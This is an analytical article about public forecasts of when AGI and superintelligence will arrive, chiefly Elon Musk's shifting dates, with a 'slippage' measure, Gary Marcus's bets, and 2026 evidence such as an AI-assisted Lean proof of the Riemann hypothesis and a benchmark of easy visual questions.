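# When xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Chinese AI firms say AGI will arrive

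## What is an AGI timeline claim, and who makes the ones examined here?

An AGI timeline claim is a public statement about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually that of people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Superintelligence, sometimes written ASI, is AI that far surpasses people in nearly all of that work. Company leaders often talk about both, including Elon Musk of xAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, and the heads of Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their claims deserve some attention because they see models before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones, but they also need to keep investors and hire researchers.

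The meaning of AGI varies from company to company, as Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) noted, and academic definitions are not much more consistent. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems out of 100 percent on ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, long-term memory and vision. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 percent and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 percent. The paper defines superintelligence separately, along with "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

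In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) describes AGI as the point where AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as going far beyond that. But he also uses "superintelligence" for systems that work in a single field, such as the "medical superintelligence" he expected within a few years. Other speakers use it to mean something smarter than all of humanity combined.

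The definition of AGI determines when someone can announce that it has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the strong claim that current systems already are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on capability levels, psychometric tests and the speed of learning new skills, and could not be judged under economic definitions without data on machines replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration than a result.

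### How the definition moves the date

"AI will be smarter than humans" could mean smarter than any one person or smarter than all of humanity collectively, and the predicted date depends on which is meant. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said in a single answer that AI "smarter than any human" was at most two years away and AI smarter than all of humanity collectively was about five years away, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. The second target is much harder because billions of people specialise, divide up work and correct each other's mistakes, so a machine could outdo any one of them without outdoing all of them together.

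The other contrast is between doing office tasks and raising economic growth. In December 2026 Suleyman forecast that models would exceed human-level performance on many, if not most, "digital knowledge work tasks", probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*). Nadella prefers to look at the economy, and Suleyman's 2025 essay mentions Nadella's idea of raising world growth to 10 percent a year. At that rate world output would double in a little over seven years, compared with about 23 years at the recent rate of about 3 percent. A model could pass the office test as soon as its developer finishes training it, but 10 percent growth also requires companies to buy it, reorganise around it and build any physical goods included in the extra output.

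*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes AI's impact as arriving in stages: a capability first exists somewhere, then products and workflows absorb it, then it affects productivity, jobs or national security. When American factories switched to electricity, gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI may not take as long, because software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months). Even so, a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

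In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the RAND review also covers, the median respondent gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of full automation of labour only by 2116. Part of that 69-year gap is the time it takes to put machines to work, and part seems to come from the wording of the questions, since different framings of the same definition can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

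### The five parts of a claim

A complete claim has a target, a date or range, a degree of confidence, an audience, and some way to check it. Few claims have all five. Suleyman's December forecast is one of the more complete. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reported, in Chinese, a much less complete claim that Musk posted on X in September 2026. A user asked how close Grok 4.8, a coming xAI model, was to AGI, and Musk answered that it would be Grok 5.

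| Part | Suleyman, December 2026 | Musk, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Above human level on many, if not most, digital knowledge work tasks | AGI, with no definition |
| Date | 2027 or 2028 | Whenever Grok 5 appears |
| Confidence | "Likely" for 2027, "certainly" for 2028 | None stated |
| Audience | A business conference | Users of X |
| Check | None offered | None offered |

Even the fuller claim is imprecise. "Many, if not most" could mean a third of tasks or two thirds, and someone would still have to choose the tasks and the people to compare the models with.

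The audience matters because it changes what the speaker stands to gain. Investors who hear a near date may find a large spending plan easier to accept. Staff and recruits want to work where something important is about to happen, and Suleyman's essay introducing Microsoft's new superintelligence team closes by inviting readers to apply for jobs on it. Speakers may want to excite or reassure the public, and may want to persuade regulators to make rules quickly or to make few of them. Public statements also have a simpler bias. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compares public predictions of human-level AI with surveys of similar groups and puts the survey dates 0 to 23 years later. It calls the comparison very cursory, but offers a plausible explanation: people seldom write books about exciting things that won't happen for a while.

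*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. But a measurable definition can still be a poor one. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft once treated AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. Profit can be measured, but they object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent.

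### Dates, probabilities, roadmaps and tests

The simplest AGI timeline claim gives a date, such as "by 2028". This kind of claim is also the easiest to prove wrong publicly, provided it is clear what counts as AGI.

A single outcome rarely refutes a forecast given as probabilities. The researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. If such machines arrived in 2028, that would not strictly refute either estimate. Judging the forecasters fairly would require many forecasts of this kind with known outcomes, and there are none yet for AGI.

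Some speakers offer a roadmap that lists stages in order without dates. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" is an example from research. It classes the frontier models of its time as "Emerging AGI" and reserves "Competent AGI", which is closer to what most people mean by AGI, for a later stage. Such a roadmap is wrong only if a stage arrives out of order or never arrives, so it can stay correct for decades.

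The remaining form is a test for whether AGI has arrived, such as a growth rate or a score of 100 percent on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. A test is not a prediction until somebody attaches a date, but a leader who chooses a demanding one is usually implying that AGI is further off than the headlines suggest.

### Horizon and slippage

The horizon of a claim is the time between the day someone makes it and the date it names. For two claims about the same target, slippage is how much later the second claim's date is than the first's, divided by the time between the claims.

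Suppose a hypothetical executive says in January 2024 that AGI will arrive by January 2027, a horizon of three years. In January 2026, the same executive says it will arrive by January 2028, a horizon of two years. The predicted date has moved one year later over two years, so the slippage is 0.5.

Zero slippage means the speaker has stuck to the date, and a negative figure means the date has come forward. At 0.5 the date keeps getting later, but the calendar still gains on it by half a year every year. If the executive carries on like this, the two years remaining in January 2026 will take four to run out, and calendar and forecast meet in January 2030. In general, with a remaining horizon $h$ and a steady slippage $s$ below 1, the wait is

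$$\frac{h}{1-s}.$$

When slippage is exactly 1, the formula has no finite answer. This is the case of the constant horizon. Someone who says "three years away" every January names a date one year later each time, so the date never gets closer. Each statement can sound reasonable on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone compares two or more.

AI forecasters have a reputation for pushing their dates back. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions and found that they most often placed AI 15 to 25 years ahead. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* traced the paper's claim that experts and non-experts predict alike to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. That error concerns who made the predictions, so the clustering at 15 to 25 years probably stands, though 95 is a small sample. In 2016 the funder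 Open Philanthropy, judging a chart by eye, estimated that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year, a slippage of 1.

More recent forecasts have moved the other way, toward earlier dates. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, a slippage of minus 13 years per calendar year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, whose criteria for AGI are easier to meet than most, the community's median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, a slippage of roughly minus 6.

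All of these figures pool many people, so the predicted arrival of AGI can stay the same number of years away even if no individual changes their date. Slippage is more informative when measured for a single speaker, provided that their definition of AGI stays the same. A leader can keep a date by quietly loosening the definition, or appear to delay by tightening it. Suleyman's wording loosened between February and December 2026, which makes any slippage figure for him doubtful.

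### The firms and the speakers

As of December 2026, the firms and the people who speak for them are these:

- xAI develops the Grok models. Musk founded it in 2023, and his rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026, a deal that, as Fortune (2026) reported, also brought together the Starlink satellite network and the social network X. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's share of that total at $250 billion.
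- Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Mark Zuckerberg, who co-founded Facebook, runs it. Two other voices matter: Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg hired in 2025 to lead the company's superintelligence work, and Yann LeCun, for years its chief AI scientist, who left at the end of 2025 to start his own company.
- Microsoft sells software and cloud computing and owns a large stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Satya Nadella is its chief executive, and in November 2026 he was defending the word "superintelligence", according to Quasim (2026), in *Microsoft CEO defends 'superintelligence' term, warns of AI security risks*. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, heads Microsoft AI and says that it stays two or three months behind the frontier on purpose.
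- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also started. It publishes open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them.
- Moonshot AI is a Beijing startup known for its Kimi models. Its founder is Yang Zhilin.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Zhang Peng is its chief executive, and the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie is a co-founder.
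- Alibaba, under its chief executive Eddie Wu, runs online shops and one of China's largest clouds, and develops the Qwen models.
- Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and develops the Ernie models. Robin Li co-founded it and leads it.
- Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and a large games business. Pony Ma is its co-founder and chief executive.

### How the quotations reach the public

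A post on X gives the speaker's own wording and the time it was posted, but it is short, as the Grok 5 reply shows. Podcasts and stage interviews leave room for reasons and follow-up questions, and a full transcript lets a reader see what the speaker was answering. But transcripts can contain errors. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of the Davos conversation, Musk says "boost age" where he plainly meant "booster stage". Transcription software could get a year wrong in the same way, so the recording is more reliable.

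Executives choose their words carefully on quarterly earnings calls, where they take questions from investors, and the transcripts are reliable. American securities law makes it risky to mislead investors about facts but protects forecasts that come with proper warnings. A spending figure from an earnings call is therefore more trustworthy than a remark about AGI from the same call.

Leaked memos can show what a leader tells staff, which may be franker than public statements, but anyone who writes to thousands of employees expects the text to leak. Outsiders also often get only a summary. Bloomberg, for example, relied on unnamed people who described the memo telling SpaceX employees the merged company's valuation.

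Translation matters most for the Chinese leaders, because most foreign readers rely on English versions of their Chinese interviews. It distorts small words of degree first. For example, the Chinese headline on the Grok 5 story says the model "has hopes of" (有望) reaching AGI, which is more cautious than Musk's reply.

Dropped words can also make a forecast look later by changing what is being predicted. In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in about five years, according to a Thai news report, อินโฟเควสท์'s *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026). *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese account by 赵, says that AI may exceed "humans" in about five years. The English headline of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, also omits "sum of all" and changes "might" to "will". Musk's forecast had hardly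 changed since his Davos answer six months earlier, but the shortened versions make it look as if he had pushed back AI smarter than any one person by about four years, a slippage of around eight years per year.

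## What dates has Elon Musk given, and how have they moved?

Elon Musk was predicting when AI would surpass people at least six years before he founded xAI. Since 2024 he has mostly given dates for when AI will be smarter than any one person and when it will be smarter than everyone combined. The table lists his main dated claims. Where he gave only a number of years, the date is calculated from the day he spoke.

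| Said | Target | Date named | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AI outperforms humans at everything | 2030 to 2040 | 13 to 23 years |
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Before July 2025 | Under 5 years |
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 | About 7 years |
| July 2023 | Superintelligence | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | 5 to 6 years |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | Around the end of 2025 | 21 months |
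| April 2024 | AI's total "sentient compute" exceeds all humans | About April 2029 | 5 years |
| May 2024 | AGI | 2025 | Under 20 months |
| December 2025 | xAI reaches AGI | Perhaps 2026 | About 12 months |
| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, no later than 2027 | 11 to 23 months |
| January 2026 | Smarter than all of humanity collectively | 2030 or 2031 | About 5 years |
| June and July 2026 | Exceeds all humans together | Mid-2030 to mid-2031 | 4 to 5 years |
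| 31 August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | "Beats" all fields | End of 2027, 2028 at the latest | 15 to 27 months |

### Before xAI

The 2017 claim was a reply to a study that expected AI to outperform humans at everything by 2060. Musk thought 2030 to 2040 more likely, according to Mehta's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. In 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in under five years, which brought the date forward by at least five years. His date moved later in May 2022, when he wrote that "2029 feels like a pivotal year" and that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) reproduced the post. In July 2023, the month he announced xAI, he put superintelligence five or six years away.

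It is hard to find a trend in these four early claims because their targets differ. The last two are also in an odd order, since superintelligence ought to come after AGI but Musk gave them almost the same date. In three of the four, he put the target five years or more away. Since 2024, he has put AI that surpasses any one person about one or two years away.

### Smarter than any one human

Musk's short forecasts began in April 2024, in an interview on X with Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. He guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", as quoted in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) accordingly reported the date as the end of 2025. Musk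 also told Tangen, less precisely, that if AGI means "smarter than the smartest human", it was "probably next year, within two years". Tangermann, in *Elon Musk Says That Within Two Years, AI Will Be Smarter*, read this as AGI by 2026. The interview therefore supports a deadline of either December 2025 or April 2026.

The next month a Google product manager, Logan Kilpatrick, asked on X how long until AGI, and Musk replied "Next year", meaning 2025. In December 2025 he told xAI's staff that the company could reach AGI within a couple of years, maybe as soon as 2026. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reports both statements. At Davos a few weeks later he said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be no later than 2027.

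On 31 August 2026 Musk posted that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", meaning any task "that doesn't require shaping atoms". He went a little further in September in a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had predicted in 2021 that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science over 10 to 20 years. Musk called that conservative and said AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest.

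The earliest date in each of Musk's predictions was 11 to 21 months away. The latest date he gave at Davos was 23 months away, and only his predictions of April 2024 ("within two years", or 24 months) and September 2026 (27 months) extended further. His first and last predictions were made more than 28 months apart, which is longer than any of the periods he predicted.

The slippage depends on which dates one compares. The April 2024 and Davos claims have nearly the same wording, so they make the fairest pair. In the 21.5 months between them, the first-named date moved 12 months, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, a slippage of about 0.56 months per month elapsed. The outer limit moved almost 21 months, from April 2026 to the end of 2027, a slippage of 0.97. If Musk's forecast kept slipping at the first rate, the predicted date would arrive in early 2028. At the second rate, it would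 take about sixty years to arrive. Two data points are too few to show which rate is better, and when slippage is close to 1, a small change in it greatly changes the projected wait.

Marcus instead compares April 2024 with August 2026, and says that all Musk did was quietly move the date from 2025 to 2027. He is right about the dates, but the targets differ. An AI could count as "smarter than any one human" if it beat people overall but was still bad at a few things, whereas one that is superhuman at "anything digital" can have no weak spots in software, images, writing or any other work done on a computer. The digital target leaves out physical work, though "all fields" may put some of it back, because Chollet's examples included chemistry, biology and archaeology, which involve laboratory work and digging. The December 2025 remark was about xAI alone, which makes it harder to satisfy than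 a claim about AI from any company. Musk could therefore consistently expect AI smarter than any person in 2026 and AI superhuman at everything digital a year later, but he has not said that this is his view.

Mehta describes the same record as a timeline that "keeps shrinking", and counts Musk's Davos forecast as moving the date closer again. That is fair for 2017 to 2024, when the date moved at least five years earlier. Since then it has moved a year later, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. The Davos forecast may sound bolder because Musk made it in January for the end of the same year, while he made the previous one in April for the end of the next.

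### Smarter than all humans together

In April 2024 Musk said that AI's total "sentient compute" would probably exceed all humans in five years, which means about April 2029. His July 2026 forecast to *The Economist*, which Ingham quotes as "in about and around five years", points to about July 2031. The slippage is

$$\frac{\text{July 2031} - \text{April 2029}}{\text{July 2026} - \text{April 2024}} = \frac{27\ \text{months}}{27\ \text{months}} = 1.$$

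This is the constant horizon, with the target five years away in both 2024 and 2026. The slippage is approximate because "five years" is a round number. If each statement could be off by half a year in either direction, the slippage is anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.4 years per year. The two targets also differ slightly. "Sentient compute" seems to mean an amount of hardware doing something like thinking, while the sum of human intelligence is harder to measure.

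Musk's date barely moved within 2026. At Davos he said 2030 or 2031, and in June and July he said four or five years, which gives the same range. Nearly all of the movement therefore came between April 2024 and January 2026. His statements in 2027 and 2028 will show whether he keeps to 2031 or still says "about five years", which would push the date back again.

Musk's most recent remarks don't clearly change his earlier forecast. On a podcast published on 1 December 2026, he said digital intelligence would surpass all of humanity by several orders of magnitude, but Radar Digital's *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god* reports no date for this. He told Tim Pool on another podcast that in 10 to 15 years there would probably be billions of robots, and AI would be several orders of magnitude smarter than all people combined. The Russian headline in Куницына (2026), *Маск: через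 10-15 лет ИИ будет умнее всех людей вместе взятых*, leaves out the orders of magnitude, which makes the forecast look like a postponement of five to ten years. But it is compatible with his earlier one, because AI would match humanity's combined intelligence before surpassing it by that much.

A change of vocabulary may make Musk's forecasts even harder to score. In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use the word "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Musk backed the idea in early October and said the term "AI" should be dropped, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск допустил, что способности ИИ превзойдут интеллект большинства людей* (2026). If every chatbot counts as superintelligence, his July 2023 forecast of superintelligence by 2028 or 2029 has come true without any technical advance. The forecast should be scored by what the word meant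 when he made it.

### The claims that have fallen due

Musk has missed every deadline that has passed. The first was July 2025, by which time he said AI would be vastly smarter than humans. GPT-5 came out a couple of weeks later and got only a little over halfway to the level of a well-educated adult on a scale developed by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Musk's April 2024 guess and his "Next year" of May 2024 both had a deadline of the end of 2025. His own later statements show that both were wrong, since at Davos in January 2026 he still placed AI smarter than any human in the future. The looser deadline of April 2026 also seems to have been missed, since in September he was still naming Grok 5, which xAI had not released, as the model that would be AGI.

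Musk has missed four deadlines, but three of them come from essentially one prediction, which he made twice in an interview and once on X within a few weeks. He also qualified his predictions with "my guess" and "probably", and someone who gives events a 60 percent chance, for example, should be wrong fairly often. The misses would be easier to excuse as bad luck if he had ever put a number on "probably", or if one of his dates had been too late instead of too early.

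Musk's next deadline is 31 December 2026, the earlier of the two dates he gave at Davos and the end of the year in which he said xAI might reach AGI. He hedged both predictions ("might", "maybe"), so the end of 2027 is a firmer test. He has predicted that by then AI will have surpassed every individual human and be superhuman at anything digital.

### What AI could do in late 2026

The best evidence for the open claims is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann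 Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the accepted statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written programs had checked the proof.

On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that it would have been huge news on any other day.

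No mathematician had proved the Riemann hypothesis in the 167 years before the AI-assisted proof. If "smarter than any one human" means going further than the best person in some demanding field, there is already a good case that AI qualifies in mathematics. But a person was closely involved in the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he directed the search, which began in an easier setting and moved to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The work took months of expert guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that *Quanta Magazine* contrasted this with OpenAI's October 2026 release of hundreds of results, most of which came from a single prompt. AI can therefore do original mathematics nearly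 alone, but the hardest result so far also needed a specialist.

The evidence on the other side comes from easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper written entirely by Google researchers, presents 544 short problems that most people can solve and that at least one leading model had got wrong. One is to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. Another is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The problems come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every problem six times.

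On a single try, the five best models got 96 to 98 percent right. Kelly and colleagues then measured how often a model would get a whole family right on four tries at each variant, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. The average for the top five fell to 85.8 percent, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra best at 92.4 percent. Claude Fable 5.2, from the same line of models that helped with the Riemann proof, reached 73.7 percent. The measure is severe because one wrong answer among a model's 24 answers to a family cuts its credit to a third. Four answers drawn at random from the six to that question will avoid the wrong one only a third of the time.

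Visual perception errors account for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and more reasoning does little to reduce these errors. When Kelly and colleagues lowered the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its sixteen-in-a-row score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

People also got some of these questions wrong, which makes the contrast between miscounted coffee mugs and the Riemann proof much less convincing as evidence that a machine can't be smarter than a person. On the first question of each family in the final set, people working without tools got 90.8 percent right, below the single-try score of the top models. The selection favoured the people, since the researchers had written the questions to trip models up and dropped those that fewer than three of four raters could solve. Nobody asked a person to be right sixteen times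 in a row. The closest comparison is the share of questions that all four raters solved with one try each, which was only 86 of 136, or 63 percent.

People and models fail at different things. Among the wider pool of candidate questions, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solve, while counting objects was easy for people but not for models. Whether Musk's Davos claim holds therefore depends on how one adds up these strengths and weaknesses, and he never said how. His August 2026 claim is easier to judge, because counting things in a picture is digital work. That claim is false if AI falls short of people on even one ordinary digital task, and in December 2026 there are clearly several.

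A year remains, and the scores are rising quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 percent on the sixteen-in-a-row measure, 24 points less than its successor. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4 percent, nine points less than GPT-6.2 Astra. This exam may well be close to solved by the end of 2027. But it tests failures that people had noticed by the middle of 2026, all on questions that take about a minute. "Anything digital" also covers editing a film or running a project for six months, and a high score on the exam would be very weak evidence that a model could do either.

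### Gary Marcus's criticism and his bets

Marcus has repeatedly offered to bet against Musk's dates. In 2022, he proposed a bet on the 2029 claim the day after Musk made it, and he called Musk's record on precise timelines "spotty" in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Within days the stake had grown to $500,000, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) published the challenge in *Fortune* as *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. After the Tangen interview, Marcus offered $1 million that AI superior to the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. The entrepreneur Damion Hankejh raised this to $10 million, the sum in the title of Marcus's open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus reports that the *Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's people about the bet and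 got no reply. He made another $1 million offer against the August 2026 claim, which also went unanswered.

Musk would have lost the 2024 bet, but his silence is poor evidence that he doubted his forecast, because a million dollars is a tiny fraction of his wealth. Ingham notes that SpaceX's flotation briefly made him a trillionaire in June 2026.

Marcus argues more broadly in his September 2026 essay that Musk keeps making the same prediction with later dates, that this helps his companies' share prices, and that reporters repeat each prediction without checking the previous one. Musk's dates support the first claim. Marcus exempts a few journalists, including Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, who challenged Musk in the July interview.

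His claims about what AI can't do have proved less accurate. He wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) describes the bet they come from, which concerns the state of AI at the end of 2027; Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. One challenge is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. The Riemann proof builds directly only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that its argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Claude must therefore have put a great deal of published mathematics into checkable form. The challenge covers arbitrary proofs, and number theory is only one branch of mathematics, but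 by late November "approximately zero" was no longer a reasonable score for that item.

Another challenge requires paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement. The Riemann proof might be of that calibre, but it involved too much human work to qualify. None of this counts towards the screenwriting challenge, which requires Oscar-quality scripts.

In Kelly and colleagues' study, three of four raters who were asked about an event that never happened answered with the name of a real treaty. Their answers contrast with Marcus's claim that smart people, unlike machines, can usually avoid making things up.

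### Wrong dates, right direction?

The best defence of Musk is that he has been too early about something that is happening. This defence is strongest for his oldest forecast, in 2017, when he gave a range of 2030 to 2040 in response to a study whose estimate was 2060. Surveyed AI researchers and Metaculus forecasters have both since moved their estimates closer to his, and by early 2026 the Metaculus median, about 2033, was inside his range.

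The case is weaker for the claims since 2024. They rest largely on extrapolating the growth of computing power, and Musk could be right about that growth without knowing when it will produce a given ability. How wrong the claims were also depends on when AI that beats any one person across the board arrives, which nobody knows yet. If it arrives at the end of 2027, the wait he put at 21 months in April 2024 will have been 45 months, a little over twice as long. If it arrives in 2033, the wait will have been about five times what he guessed. Taking twice as long as predicted is fairly common in large engineering projects, but taking five times as long would mean that his guess carried almost no information about the date.

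When Musk says "next year or the year after," it reasonably suggests that he expects AI to overtake people soon. It gives little help in choosing between 2028 and 2033, because he would very likely have said the same thing whether AGI was coming in 2028 or 2033. His 2022 claim that he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029 was less dramatic and still has three years to run. After the results of late 2026, it looks like a better forecast than anything he has said since about AI surpassing a single human.

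## What reasons does Musk give, and what does he claim for xAI's own models?

Musk based his forecast for the end of 2025 on rapid growth in AI hardware and frequent advances in software. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen that the computers dedicated to AI were increasing "at least by a factor of 10 every year", and perhaps every six to nine months, according to DailyAI. He also said that software breakthroughs were coming almost daily.

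### From more hardware to human-level AI

If hardware grows tenfold every $T$ months, it grows by a factor of $10^{12/T}$ every year. Across Musk's range, that factor is 10 if $T$ is 12, about 22 if it is 9, and 100 if it is 6. Over the 21 months to the end of 2025, hardware would grow by a factor of 56 at the slowest rate and about 3,200 at the fastest.

Measured growth has been slower. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold about every 18 months. Epoch measured single training runs, while Musk meant all the computers working on AI, but single training runs are what produce a smarter model. Musk's own plans were also closer to Epoch's figure. He told Tangen that xAI was training Grok 2 on 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and that Grok 3 would need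 100,000, a fivefold increase.

Even a correct growth rate doesn't give a date. If human-level AI needs $K$ times the computing power of April 2024, the wait is

$$T \times \log_{10} K \ \text{months}.$$

Musk gave a range for $T$ but said nothing about $K$. His 21 months imply that $K$ is between 56 and 3,200, but he gave no reason to expect human-level AI in that range rather than at a million. Researchers have found regular relationships between the computing power used to train a model and how well it predicts text, but none of these shows how good the predictions must be before the model is smarter than every person. Better software would lower $K$ by an unknown amount. If $K$ were in Musk's implied range and computing power grew tenfold every 18 months, human-level AI would arrive between late 2026 and the middle of 2029. The missed date alone therefore doesn't show whether Musk only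 overestimated the growth of hardware or the whole approach was wrong.

The hardware argument works better for his other forecast, that AI's total "sentient compute" would exceed that of all humans by about 2029. Once a model can do one person's work, more chips mean more copies of it. If hardware grew tenfold a year, it would increase about 1,800-fold between the end of 2025 and April 2029. To match eight billion people by then, AI would have to be doing the work of about 4.5 million people at the end of 2025, which is not absurd for software that can be copied. But the copies would share blind spots, so they might still be worse than humanity at correcting their mistakes.

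In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (July 2026), Musk said that Chinese companies were doing very well with relatively little computing power, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was getting close to Anthropic's Fable, which he called clearly the smartest model. He took this to mean that China might lead once it had more chips. It also means that developers with very different amounts of hardware can build models of similar ability, which makes it hard to predict from hardware trends when AGI will arrive.

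In the same interview he also argued from what AI can already do. He said AI was better at writing software than at least 90 percent of professional engineers, would soon be better than 99 percent, and would then reach "Stockfish level", after the chess program that easily beats the world's best players. He said the same would happen in everything else. This is a better argument than the one from hardware because it begins with an ability, but the step from software to everything else is doubtful. A computer can run code and check whether it works, so a developer can train a model on a huge number of attempts without a person grading them. It is much harder to check automatically whether a business plan or a film script is any good.

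Musk also told The Economist that AI progress was "pretty much happening as I thought it would", although the date he gave Tangen had passed.

### Chips, electricity and data

The Irish Times (2024) reported that the Tangen forecast depended on the supply of electricity and hardware keeping up. Musk said that chips had been the main constraint in 2023, that a shortage of voltage transformers was now adding to it, and that electricity would probably be the biggest hurdle for the next three years. HeraldLIVE (2024) reported him saying that a lack of advanced chips was still holding up the training of xAI's Grok 2. He was confident that the industry would overcome all these constraints.

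His forecast about electricity has held up better than his forecast about intelligence. In July 2026 he said that outside China, factories were making AI chips faster than new electricity was coming online, and that power and cooling were a slightly tighter limit than chips. In China, chips were the tighter limit, because the country has plenty of electricity but American export controls keep out the latest chips. His solution for the rest of the world is to put data centres in space, after which he expects chips to become the limit again.

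These limits weaken the hardware argument. Musk himself said that AI is limited by whichever input is scarcest, and chips are no use without electricity. For computing power to grow tenfold a year, the electricity supply for AI would have to grow nearly as fast, after allowing for gains in chip efficiency, and power stations and transformers take years to build.

The other limit Musk mentioned to Tangen was training data. He expected developers to fill the gap with synthetic data, which models generate, and real-world video, which Tesla's cars collect in large amounts.

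### Grok 5 as AGI

In September 2025 Musk began to tie AGI to a particular product, Grok 5. He posted on X that xAI now had "a chance of reaching AGI" with it, and added "Never thought that before", as quoted in TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* (2025). By November he had put the chance at about 10 percent, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). At an investment conference that month, he said Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), twice as many as the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4. He also said it would understand live video, make its own tools, and be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, by a significant margin.

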